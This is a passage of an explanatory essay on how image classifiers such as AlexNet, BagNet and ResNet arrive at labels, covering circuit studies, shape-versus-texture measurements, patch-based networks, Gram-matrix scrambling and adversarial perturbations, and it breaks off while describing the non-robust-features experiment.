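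The car detector's weights constrain how features are arranged only within the unit's own window. At this depth, InceptionV1 has reduced a 224-pixel image to a 14 × 14 grid, so neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart. Its largest filters there are 5 × 5, so they compare features whose centres are up to 64 pixels apart vertically or horizontally, less than a third of the image's width. That distance could span most of a car that appears small in the image, but only a door and a wheel in a close-up. The network later averages its final features over all positions, so the car's location in the picture matters little. The car detector is therefore good evidence that the network is sensitive to how neighbouring parts fit together, but weaker evidence that it is sensitive to the layout of a whole image.

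InceptionV1 also has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a much simpler method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Units for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side. But some connections run more directly from parts to the later head detectors, bypassing the left and right pathways.

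The car feature is harder to trace to a label because, in the next layer, the network spreads it over several units that mostly detect dogs, a phenomenon Olah and colleagues call superposition. The account of simpler circuits has also changed. In 2020 the curve detectors in InceptionV1 looked like separate units, each tuned to one orientation. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) recovered a single feature with several dimensions that stays active for curves at every orientation and encodes the angle internally. The network still detects curves, but listing its units one by one can make one feature look like many.

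### How much shape the hidden units carry

Individual circuits leave open how common such features are. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated this for whole layers. They repainted photographs of single objects with five different textures and formed two kinds of image pair. A shape pair is the same photograph in two textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture. For each unit i, they calculated how closely its responses to the two members of a pair, a and b, rise and fall together over many pairs:

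$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_i^a, z_i^b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_i^a)\,\mathrm{Var}(z_i^b)}}$$

A unit that detects a horse's outline responds strongly to both a striped and a dotted horse and weakly to both a striped and a dotted aeroplane, so its correlation over shape pairs is high. A unit that detects stripes has a high correlation over texture pairs. The researchers added up the correlations of all the units in a layer, then applied a softmax to the totals and a baseline for everything else to get each one's share of the layer.

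In the last stage of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method assigned 349 of 2,048 units to shape and 692 to texture. From the first stage to the last, the share for shape grew from 12.5% to 17.0%, while the share for texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. Deeper networks had slightly more shape units, with 371 in ResNet-152. The hierarchical account predicts this increase in shape units with depth, although texture units still outnumbered them.

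By the same method, a version of BagNet, the patch-scoring network that Brendel and Bethge designed, had 276 shape units, although its units receive input from only 9 × 9 pixels and cannot respond to the outline of anything larger. The method can count such units as shape units because two copies of a photograph in different textures share small contours as well as an outline, and because a softmax gives every factor some share even when its correlations are zero. Most of the 349 units are therefore not evidence that the network recognises overall shape, and the difference of 73 units between the two networks is more informative.

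Islam and colleagues also froze the trained ResNet-50 and trained a small read-out module to mark which pixels belonged to the object. The module's markings overlapped with the correct regions by 79.8% on average, compared with 58.0% for a network with random weights and 82.2% when they trained the whole network for the task. When the module also had to name the object at each pixel, it scored 61.6%. On the repainted photographs, the scores fell to 45.7% for marking the object and 8.5% for naming it as well, which suggests that the modules relied heavily on texture.

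### Information that a network holds and information it uses

The main objection to this evidence is that a researcher may be able to decode information from a layer that the network does not use to choose its label, as with Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet. Kubilius and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring how similar a network's own values are for different shapes and comparing the results with human judgements, without training a decoder. They note that a decoder can sort the nine invented shapes into spiky, smooth and cube-like using even a simple single-layer model's values, although the similarities between those values do not follow the three groups. But the similarities between a network's values do not determine its labels either.

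Islam and colleagues came closer to testing what the network uses by setting selected units to zero. In a version with a simpler read-out, removing the 300 units most specific to shape lowered the score for naming the object at each pixel from 50.9% to 38.0%. Removing 300 texture units lowered it to 37.6%, and removing 300 other units to 40.0%, so the choice of units made little difference. These figures measure the effect on the read-out module's output, not on the network's own label.

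A larger share for shape also does not mean that a network labels photographs more accurately. Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, applied the same method to a ResNet-18 throughout its training on small photographs, a fifth of which had randomised labels. For roughly the first 40 passes through the training data, the share for shape rose and fell with the network's error on new photographs. The correlation was 0.90 up to pass 12 and 0.77 from there to pass 41, then disappeared. The relation was weak on a second dataset and reversed when 60% of the labels were randomised, so neither a high nor a low share reliably indicates good performance.

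Supporters of the overall-pattern view can answer with experiments that change the network and then check its labels. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused InceptionV1 to misclassify animals that faced right. If the network used only fur and eyes in any arrangement, its errors should not have depended on direction. This is evidence that the network uses the detector on ordinary images, but it concerns only one detector and does not show whether the same is true for vehicles.

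Researchers have since automated the search for circuits. *EXP-CAM* (2025) reports that Rajaram and colleagues (2024) extracted the parts of a vision model responsible for a concept and changed the model's predictions by editing those parts. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit for each visual concept, and notes that such research remains limited for images. In vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identified the individual connections that support a label, and found that combining the circuits for different classes was enough to tell the classes apart without further training.

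These methods can locate the pathway behind a label, but the pathway could carry either a texture or an arrangement of parts, and it is difficult to tell which. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found similar features and circuits in transformers, but explains that visual features are often hard to describe in words and that the large number of image patches makes circuits hard to trace.

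Doshi, Konkle and colleagues addressed this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) by controlling the images as well. They generated sets of 16 square patches that form one object in one order and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model got credit only if it named both objects correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about 1.2% of the time. Two of the 86 models tested were vision transformers of the same size and about equal accuracy on ImageNet. The one trained on labels scored 23.61%, while SigLIP, which learned to match images with captions, scored 77.78%. BagNets scored near chance.

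The researchers then restricted which patches could exchange information in a middle layer of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that had scored 61.11%. Its score dropped sharply when each patch could exchange information only with patches up to two steps away, but hardly changed when each could do so only with more distant patches. Its labels therefore depended on how distant parts of the image were arranged. But the highest-scoring models were transformers trained without labels or with captions, so this success does not carry over to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, like the one that labelled the stripes.

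### What this view predicts for the striped image

On the overall-pattern view, one explanation for the school bus label is that the stripes match the general look of a bus seen from the side, with its long yellow panels, black rails and row of dark windows. If so, the bus logit for the stripes should be about as high as for photographs of buses. It should fall if someone turns the bands upright, cuts the image into pieces and shuffles them, or leaves only a single edge. Units that detect rows of windows or long vehicle bodies should also respond to the bands.

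The other explanation is a forced choice, in which no label fits the stripes well and "school bus" is the least bad option. Kubilius and colleagues suggest a similar reason why their networks occasionally beat people at naming drawings. The networks had fewer names to choose from, and an iron is easier to recognise when "hat" is not an option. If the choice is forced, the bus logit for the stripes should be well below that for a real bus, with the other logits lower still.

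Even so, if the other 999 labels are tied, a confidence of 99.6% requires the bus logit to exceed them by about 12.4. A weak preference among poor options would not produce such a large gap, though an evolutionary search that rewards confidence could have found an image that does. If the forced choice explains the result, a network retrained with an extra label for hazard tape should give the stripes that label and still recognise real buses.

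## The case that networks respond to local patterns wherever they occur

On the local-pattern view, a network labels an image mostly by adding up evidence from small patterns, such as yellow-black edges. It would then label the striped image "school bus" because the image contains many small patterns typical of school buses, whether or not they are arranged like a bus.

Before deep learning, image classifiers called bag-of-features models were designed to respond to local patterns wherever they occurred. They borrowed a method for sorting documents that counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. For images, the "words" were clusters of similar small patches, and a classifier chose the label from the counts. According to Brendel and Bethge, such models ranked the correct label among their top five for up to 75% of ImageNet photographs, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

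### A network that works from small patches

Brendel and Bethge designed BagNet to see how well a modern network could do under the same restriction. They took ResNet-50 and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the features at one position without drawing on neighbouring positions. The receptive field of the final features therefore stops growing at 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version. BagNet labels an image in four steps:

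1. It converts each small patch of the image into 2,048 features.
2. A linear classifier converts those features into one logit per label for that patch.
3. The network averages each label's logits over all the patches.
4. Softmax turns the averages into confidences.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to

$$z_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

where f(x_p) stands for the features of patch p, w_c for the weights of label c, and N for the number of patches. The sum comes out the same in any order, so the position of a patch has no effect on the label. Nor does any patch change how much another one counts.

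The table shows how well this works. The top-1 figures come from later measurements by Doshi and colleagues. Brendel and Bethge give the top-5 figures for the two larger patch sizes, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) lists the top-5 figure for 9-pixel patches.

| Patch width | Share of a 224-pixel image | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
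|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.38% | 70.0% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.08% | 80.5% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.28% | 87.6% |

The copy of AlexNet that labelled the stripes had a top-1 accuracy of 57.4%. A network that never combines features across more than 33 pixels can therefore label photographs slightly better than AlexNet did, so AlexNet's accuracy is no reason to think it had learned the layout of objects. Depth may not be essential either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches* compared images with 2,048 randomly chosen ImageNet patches and fed the results to a classifier with one hidden layer. This classifier did about as well as a BagNet with similar patches.

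Because BagNets add up the logits from each patch, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches contributed to a label. BagNets identified book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, so they confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, since people in the training photographs tend to hold the fish up. The transition from suit to neck counted as evidence for a groom. These patterns predict the label in ImageNet, although several of them aren't part of the object.

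The exact size of each patch's logit hardly affects accuracy. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch logit in the 33-pixel version with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, so the network only counted the patches above the threshold. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

### A toy striped bus

A toy version of this network, with invented numbers, shows how the number of striped patches affects its confidence that an image shows a school bus. It divides the image into 49 patches, seven rows of seven. A striped patch has a school bus logit of 8, a plain patch has 0, and the other 999 labels have a logit of 0 in every patch. With five striped patches, the average bus logit is 5 × 8 / 49 = 0.82, and the confidence is e^0.82 / (e^0.82 + 999), or about 0.2%.

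| Striped patches | Average bus logit | Confidence in "school bus" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.2% |
| 25 | 4.08 | 5.6% |
| 44 | 7.18 | 57% |
| 49 | 8.00 | 75% |

The confidence is 0.2% whether the five striped patches form a row, sit in the corners or are scattered. Adding more striped patches raises it, but for five alone to reach 75%, each would need a logit of about 78. An artificial image can fill every patch with the same evidence, whereas a photograph of a bus also contains road, sky and trees. Brendel and Bethge make the same point with bicycles. For a model of this kind, an image of five unconnected wheels is better evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

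The evolved images behaved somewhat like this. When Nguyen and colleagues removed repeated elements, confidence fell slightly. Removing five of the 49 striped patches in the toy example lowers confidence by much more, 18 percentage points, but the evolved images started with confidence close to 100%. If each striped patch had a logit of 15, the full image would have a confidence of 99.97%, and removing five patches would lower it only to 99.86%, even though the average logit would drop from 15 to about 13.5. A small loss of confidence is therefore compatible with counting.

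Nguyen and colleagues also point to an earlier experiment in which a search for high-scoring images without CPPNs still produced features, such as a fox's ears, repeated across the picture. That repetition is harder to attribute to the encoding.

Whether a patch contains stripes depends on its size. In the formula used earlier to illustrate a CPPN, each band is 32 pixels high. A 9-pixel patch would cross the edge of a band at only a quarter of vertical positions and would otherwise be all yellow or all black. A 33-pixel patch would always include an edge. Brendel and Bethge did not run BagNets on fooling images, but comparing the three BagNet versions on the stripes would help to separate a response to colour from a response to edges.

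### Statistics without positions

BagNets have to ignore arrangement. Whether ordinary networks do so as well is a separate question, and some of the evidence comes from work on generating textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, summarised an image by how strongly pairs of features in VGG-19 respond at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

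A layer's Gram matrix is the table of all its values G_ij, where G_ij is the sum of F_ik × F_jk over all positions k, and F_ik is the output of filter i at position k. Suppose filter A detects yellow above black and filter B detects black above yellow. If A gives 2, 0, 2, 0 over four positions and B gives 0, 2, 0, 2, then G_AA = 8, G_BB = 8 and G_AB = 0. If the edges move so that A gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and B gives 0, 0, 2, 2, all three values stay the same. The matrix records which features occur, how strongly, and which ones occur together, but not where they occur.

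To make a new image, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices in several layers of VGG-19 matched those of an original image. For natural textures, the results were almost indistinguishable from the originals. For a photograph of an object, the method kept small regions intact but lost their overall arrangement. The method failed when the network had random weights, so it depended on the features the network had learned.

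Brendel and Bethge then tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled in this way. Its accuracy (evidently top-5) fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They report that people find the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but give no human accuracy figure. The result bears on what the network uses, because VGG-16 classified the scrambled photographs without further training.

Gatys and colleagues had already found that a classifier loses little accuracy without information about position. Their linear classifier, trained on the Gram matrices of VGG-19's last pooling layer, reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the full network. They consider this unsurprising because the task is to name the object, not locate it.

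These results support the local-pattern view less strongly than they seem to, because a statistic can ignore position without being local. A unit in the last pooling layer of VGG-19 has a receptive field 268 pixels wide by the formula given earlier, which is wider than the whole image. Such a unit could in principle respond to windows above wheels, and the Gram matrix would preserve that response while discarding its location. The field is still 124 pixels wide one pooling layer earlier. Influence is concentrated near the centre of the field, so the true scale is probably smaller, but we cannot tell from the matrices how much smaller. BagNets are better evidence on this point because their design strictly limits the size of a pattern.

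The method also worked poorly on some very regular structures, such as brick walls. A scrambled version of the striped bus might therefore keep its yellow-black edges but lose its long straight bands. If AlexNet still labelled it "school bus" with a similar logit, that would be good evidence that the edges were enough for that label.

The patterns a network pools need not be ones that people would name. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, computed Gram matrices for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". They then grouped the images by the similarity of their matrices, without using the human labels. Across 12 networks, the best grouping carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, roughly half of the possible 5.5.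 A classifier trained on the same matrices might recover more. Still, the images whose matrices are most similar to that of a plainly "striped" image may not be ones that people would call striped.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with standard networks in several other ways, the simplest of which was to correlate their logits. The correlation with VGG-16 was 0.70 for the 9-pixel BagNet, 0.79 for the 17-pixel one and 0.88 for the 33-pixel one. Brendel and Bethge rightly treat this as only a first hint, since two networks that are both usually correct will agree on many images however they work. Their finding that BagNets and ordinary networks tend to have trouble with the same labels is also only a hint, for the same reason.

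A better test looks for interactions between distant parts of an image. In a BagNet, changes to well-separated patches have effects that add up exactly:

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the logit for a label, x is the image, and each δ is a change to one patch. If hiding the front wheel of a bus lowers the logit by 2 and hiding the rear wheel lowers it by 2, hiding both must lower it by 4. If the logit instead depends on the two wheels appearing together, hiding either one could lower it by 3, and hiding both could still lower it by only 3.

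Brendel and Bethge divided photographs into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, which hid about a quarter of the image. They replaced the patches one at a time and then all at once, and correlated the sum of the individual changes in each network's output with the change from replacing them all together. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

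They also used BagNets to predict which parts of a photograph other networks depend on. They hid the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a BagNet scored highest, about 13% of the image, and measured how confident the other networks remained in the original label. For comparison, they hid squares chosen with four kinds of attribution map, which assign each pixel a share of the responsibility for a prediction. These maps had an advantage because they came from the tested network itself. The table shows the average remaining confidence, where a lower value means that the hidden squares mattered more.

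| Network | Squares chosen by BagNets (range over three versions) | Squares chosen by the best attribution map |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151–0.193 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263–0.291 | 0.379 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326–0.359 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371–0.394 | 0.479 |

For the three deeper networks, every BagNet did better than the best map, so these networks depend on much the same places as BagNets do, though they may use them differently. For example, a wheel matters both to a network that counts wheels and to one that checks whether the wheel is below a window. The deeper networks also kept more of their confidence, which Brendel and Bethge take as a sign that these networks draw on larger spatial relationships.

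The scrambling test has a similar gap, because the texture method doesn't work with ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that were not fully understood in 2019. Those networks therefore have no result comparable to VGG-16's. The masking test did not include AlexNet. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a bag-of-features strategy at least in part, and that VGG-16 follows it particularly closely.

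### Is local evidence all that a network uses?

One objection is that BagNets show only that local evidence is enough to label ImageNet photographs, and a standard network trained on the same photographs could also use other evidence. Brendel and Bethge themselves later helped work out an example of this in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020).

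In one test, people and networks had to tell whether an image contained a closed outline. Each image had one main figure made of three to nine straight lines, either closed or with a gap, and several shorter open figures as distractors. People were right 88.39% of the time. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches reached nearly 90%, even though the task seems to require following a line all the way round. Its heatmaps showed that it used loose ends on short edges. The distractors in the training images had only long edges, so a loose end on a short edge meant the main figure was open.

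A standard ResNet-50 scored 99.95% without relying heavily on short edges. Funke and colleagues tested this by changing the distractors so that they often had short edges too. BagNet failed on these images, but ResNet-50 still did well. However, ResNet-50's accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, so it had not learned what a closed outline is either. Ruling out one local feature therefore does not show that a network recognises the whole figure.

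Defenders of the local-pattern view can reply that training rewards a network only for telling the labels apart, and that the interaction and scrambling tests examined ordinary networks, not BagNets. This reply is strong for VGG-16 but weaker for ResNets, because it doesn't explain their interactions over long distances.

More recent work suggests that the patterns networks use are small but not necessarily textures. Burgert and colleagues cut photographs into a grid, shuffled the pieces and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. A ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83% after a 3 × 3 shuffle and only 28% after a 6 × 6 shuffle. When they smoothed away fine texture but left the main edges, it kept 80%. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours and parts within a small region. The line between texture and local shape is not sharp,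 however, and the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told Quanta Magazine, in *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, that texture can be thought of as shape at a fine scale.

The drop to 28% doesn't rule out the idea that ResNet-50 works like a BagNet, which uses 33-pixel windows. The pieces in a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of those windows fit inside a piece without crossing a cut, compared with about a third for the 75-pixel pieces of the 3 × 3 grid. A network that pooled 33-pixel patterns would therefore also lose nearly all its evidence in the finer shuffle. The result fits a network that depends on patterns a few dozen pixels wide, and it counts against one that needs only much finer texture.

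A network trained on images that have been cut up and shuffled can adapt to the cuts. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 learned to tell which image generator had made a picture. When it was trained and tested on pictures cut into 32-pixel pieces and shuffled, it was right 99.43% of the time. With 8-pixel pieces, it was right 92.49% of the time. Generators may leave traces in fine detail that everyday objects do not, so this is better evidence of how much a network can learn from small pieces than of what it uses to recognise those objects.

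Some designers now deliberately combine local and global evidence. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) describes a system for diagnosing a muscle disease. The system pairs a 33-pixel BagNet with a separate branch for global features, partly because the BagNet's local evidence is easier to inspect.

Training can also reduce a network's reliance on local shape without any change of design. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle, instead of 28%. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%, and people kept 76%. Other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and MobileNet variants, still depended heavily on local shape.

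## The case that networks add up many small input values

On the small-values view, a network's label can depend on visible features, such as a row of windows or a yellow-black edge, and also on differences in pixel values that nobody would notice, because thousands of these differences push a logit in the same direction. The main evidence comes from adversarial perturbations.

### The first invisible perturbations

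Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would give an image a label of their choice:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

Here x is the image, r is the change, f gives the network's label and l is the chosen label. The last condition keeps all n pixel values within the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate search that follows the gradient.

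"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes a search for small changes to an image that make a network mislabel it. The search succeeded on every image tested. With AlexNet, it changed correctly labelled photographs so that the network labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

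Random changes to an image affect a network much less than changes chosen to mislead it, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, misleading changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable to people, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly.

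Some perturbations also cause errors in networks other than the one they were made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit collection. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations made for one network to a standard deviation of 0.1, the other network got 43% of the images wrong, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. The networks shared no training images, so their shared weakness probably comes from something common to both halves of the data.

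Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the misclassified images lie in extremely rare pockets spread densely among ordinary images, much as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. They did not explain why training would produce such pockets.

### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation a year later. They started with a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, giving a score of w·x. To raise the score as much as possible without changing any input by more than ε, one increases the inputs with positive weights by ε and decreases those with negative weights by ε. The score then rises by

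$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight.

*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), a blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, works through a case with ten inputs and weights of +1 or −1. The original score is −3, which the model converts to a probability of 4.7%. Moving each input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 10 × 0.5 = 5 to the score, raising it to 2 and the probability to 88%.

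An image has so many input values that changing each one slightly can change a linear model's score a lot. Suppose the model takes a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, and every weight has a size of 0.01. If each value changes by 0.004, or about one brightness step, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.004, which is about 6. If this score is the logit for "school bus" and the other logits stay the same, the odds of that label (its confidence divided by the confidence in everything else) increase by a factor of e^6, or about 400. A confidence of 1% becomes about 80%.

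If the same changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel. Their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That square root is about 388 here, so the score moves by only 388 × 0.01 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016, which changes the odds by less than 2%. Visible noise can therefore leave a network's label unchanged even though a much fainter change can alter it.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how each pixel value affects the training loss J, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, and moves every value by the same amount in the harmful direction:

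$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big)$$

A single step with ε = 0.007 changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph without visibly changing the photograph. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, a step of 0.1 caused a convolutional network to mislabel 87% of the test images, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. That step was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values, so it may have been visible.

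"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an experiment that varied ε, the size of the perturbation added to an image of a handwritten digit. As ε changed, the logits (the network's raw scores for each label) followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of values. This counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets of the input space. It also suggests why a perturbation that fools one network can fool another, since two networks with similar weights will be sensitive to similar directions.

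Training with random noise gave almost no protection. A digit network trained this way still mislabelled 86.2% of perturbed images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary one. Training on images perturbed in the same way as the test images, now called adversarial training, reduced the error to 17.9%.

### A linear classifier whose weights are visible

Karpathy tested the argument on a classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and trained a single layer of weights on them. Each label has 12,288 weights, one for each colour value, so they can be displayed as an image, or template. Adding a faint copy of the goldfish template to a photograph or to random noise increases the "goldfish" score.

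How much an image had to change to fool the classifier depended on regularisation, which here meant penalising large weights. Strong regularisation produced smooth templates, and fooling the classifier then required noticeable changes. With very little regularisation, the altered images were virtually indistinguishable from the originals, yet the classifier gave the wrong label with 100% confidence. A model that adds up many inputs is easy to fool only if its weights are large and fine-grained enough.

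The best version of this classifier labelled only 3% of photographs correctly, far fewer than AlexNet, so a weighted sum of raw pixels is a poor explanation of how AlexNet recognises a bus. The view that networks add up many small input values is more plausible as a claim about the whole network's sensitivity. AlexNet may build useful features from edges and colours, and many faint changes to the input may still be able to push those features in a chosen direction.

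### Confidence far from the training data

Goodfellow and colleagues also applied the linear argument to nonsense inputs. They tested a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, in addition to the digit network that gave confident labels to random noise. The CIFAR-10 network gave some label a confidence above 50% for 93.4% of noise inputs. A single-layer softmax model for digits did so for 59.8%, so the problem does not require a deep network. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored points, did not give any noise input a label with confidence above 50%.

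These inputs are more extreme than fooling images. The noise had an average of 0 and no upper or lower limit, so about half the values given to the digit models were negative, although real digit images contain only values from 0 to 1. The labels were also very uneven. The deep digit network labelled 45.3% of its false positives "5" and none of them "8".

Researchers started from random noise and took one gradient step towards a chosen label. On CIFAR-10 this succeeded every time for "frog" and "truck", 24.7% of the time for "airplane", and 75.3% of the time on average. They concluded that fooling a network does not require regular patterns, and the later single-pixel searches confirmed this.

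The proof by Hein and colleagues explains why a ReLU network's confidence can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data:

1. While the set of ReLUs that output zero stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The input moves along a straight line, and because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave a region and return to it. After a finite number of crossings, it must stay in one region.
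3. In that last region, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. Unless two labels tie for the steepest slope, one logit pulls further and further ahead.
4. Softmax turns the growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose one label's logit grows by 1 for each unit of α and the other 999 logits grow by 0.5. If we ignore the constants, the first logit leads each of the others by 5 at α = 10, and the confidence is about 13%. At α = 20 the lead is 10 and the confidence is 96%. At α = 40 the confidence is 99.9998%, although the input has only become a stronger version of the same thing.

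Hein and colleagues also tested the effect of limiting pixel values. They multiplied random noise by increasing amounts until a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then cut the values back to the valid range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the resulting images, even though they contained no object. At a factor of 8.1, the cut leaves nearly nine-tenths of the values at their maximum, so the images are mostly white with darker specks.

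Different training can prevent much of this overconfidence. After ordinary training, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5% on smoothed noise. Training it to be unsure about such noise reduced this to 10%, the minimum for ten labels. But when the researchers adjusted each noise value by up to 0.3 to raise the confidence, it rose to 98.5%. Training on adjusted noise reduced that figure to 11.2% without making the network less accurate on photographs.

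High confidence on inputs far from the training data does not favour the small-values view over the local-pattern view, because the proof applies whatever features the network has learned. A network that counts stripe edges can become more confident as an image fills with high-contrast edges, and a network sensitive to faint pixel values can become more confident as those values grow.

### What linearity leaves unexplained

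Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument leaves out the original score, w·x. Adding inputs increases the effect of a perturbation, but it also increases the original score, and the ratio between the two stays constant if the pixels and weights keep the same distributions. In the worked example above, a shift of 6 is large only if the original lead is small, and a model with more inputs might have a larger lead or smaller weights.

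One experiment tested whether a smaller change per pixel can fool a classifier that has more inputs. The images were handwritten 3s and 7s, enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. A linear classifier misclassified 2.7% of the digits at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of them took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the extra inputs did not reduce the change needed. However, enlarging an image adds few new details, so the result does not rule out an effect of having more independent inputs.

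Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. Changing its answer required lightening the black half past mid-grey, which a person would also regard as a change of class.

Their own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies close to the data. Suppose one input is +1 for buses and −1 for everything else, while a second input hardly varies in photographs, staying between −0.01 and +0.01. A classifier with the score

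$$s = x_1 + 20\,x_2$$

labels every photograph correctly, because the second term never exceeds 0.2. But from a bus at (1, 0), lowering the second input by slightly more than 0.05 makes the score negative. If the classifier had used only the first input, that input would have had to fall by more than 1. Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers tilted more when they overfitted the training data, and that proper regularisation avoided the strongest perturbations. Karpathy's templates behaved similarly.

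Another objection is that the linear explanation wrongly assumes deep networks are linear near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated where networks switch from one linear piece to another. An image and its perturbed version usually lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but small contributions can still add up across many pieces if the slopes do not change too much. The success of a single gradient step shows that the contributions often do add up.

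### Tiny signals that predict the label

The linear argument explains how faint changes can add up, but not why a network would give weight to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the network does so because some faint patterns really do help to predict the label. They call these patterns non-robust features. For a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful but non-robust if

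$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

The first condition means that the feature agrees with the label on average. The second means that it disagrees on average once an adversary applies the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set. Suppose a faint grain averages +0.002 in photographs of buses and −0.002 in other photographs. The grain identifies buses perfectly, but a shift of 0.004 per pixel reverses its sign. Ordinary training rewards a network for using the grain just as it does for using wheels.

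The researchers tested this with a training set in which almost every label looks wrong to a person. They took a photograph, chose a target label and altered the photograph slightly until a standard network gave it that label. They then stored the altered image under the target label, so an image that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

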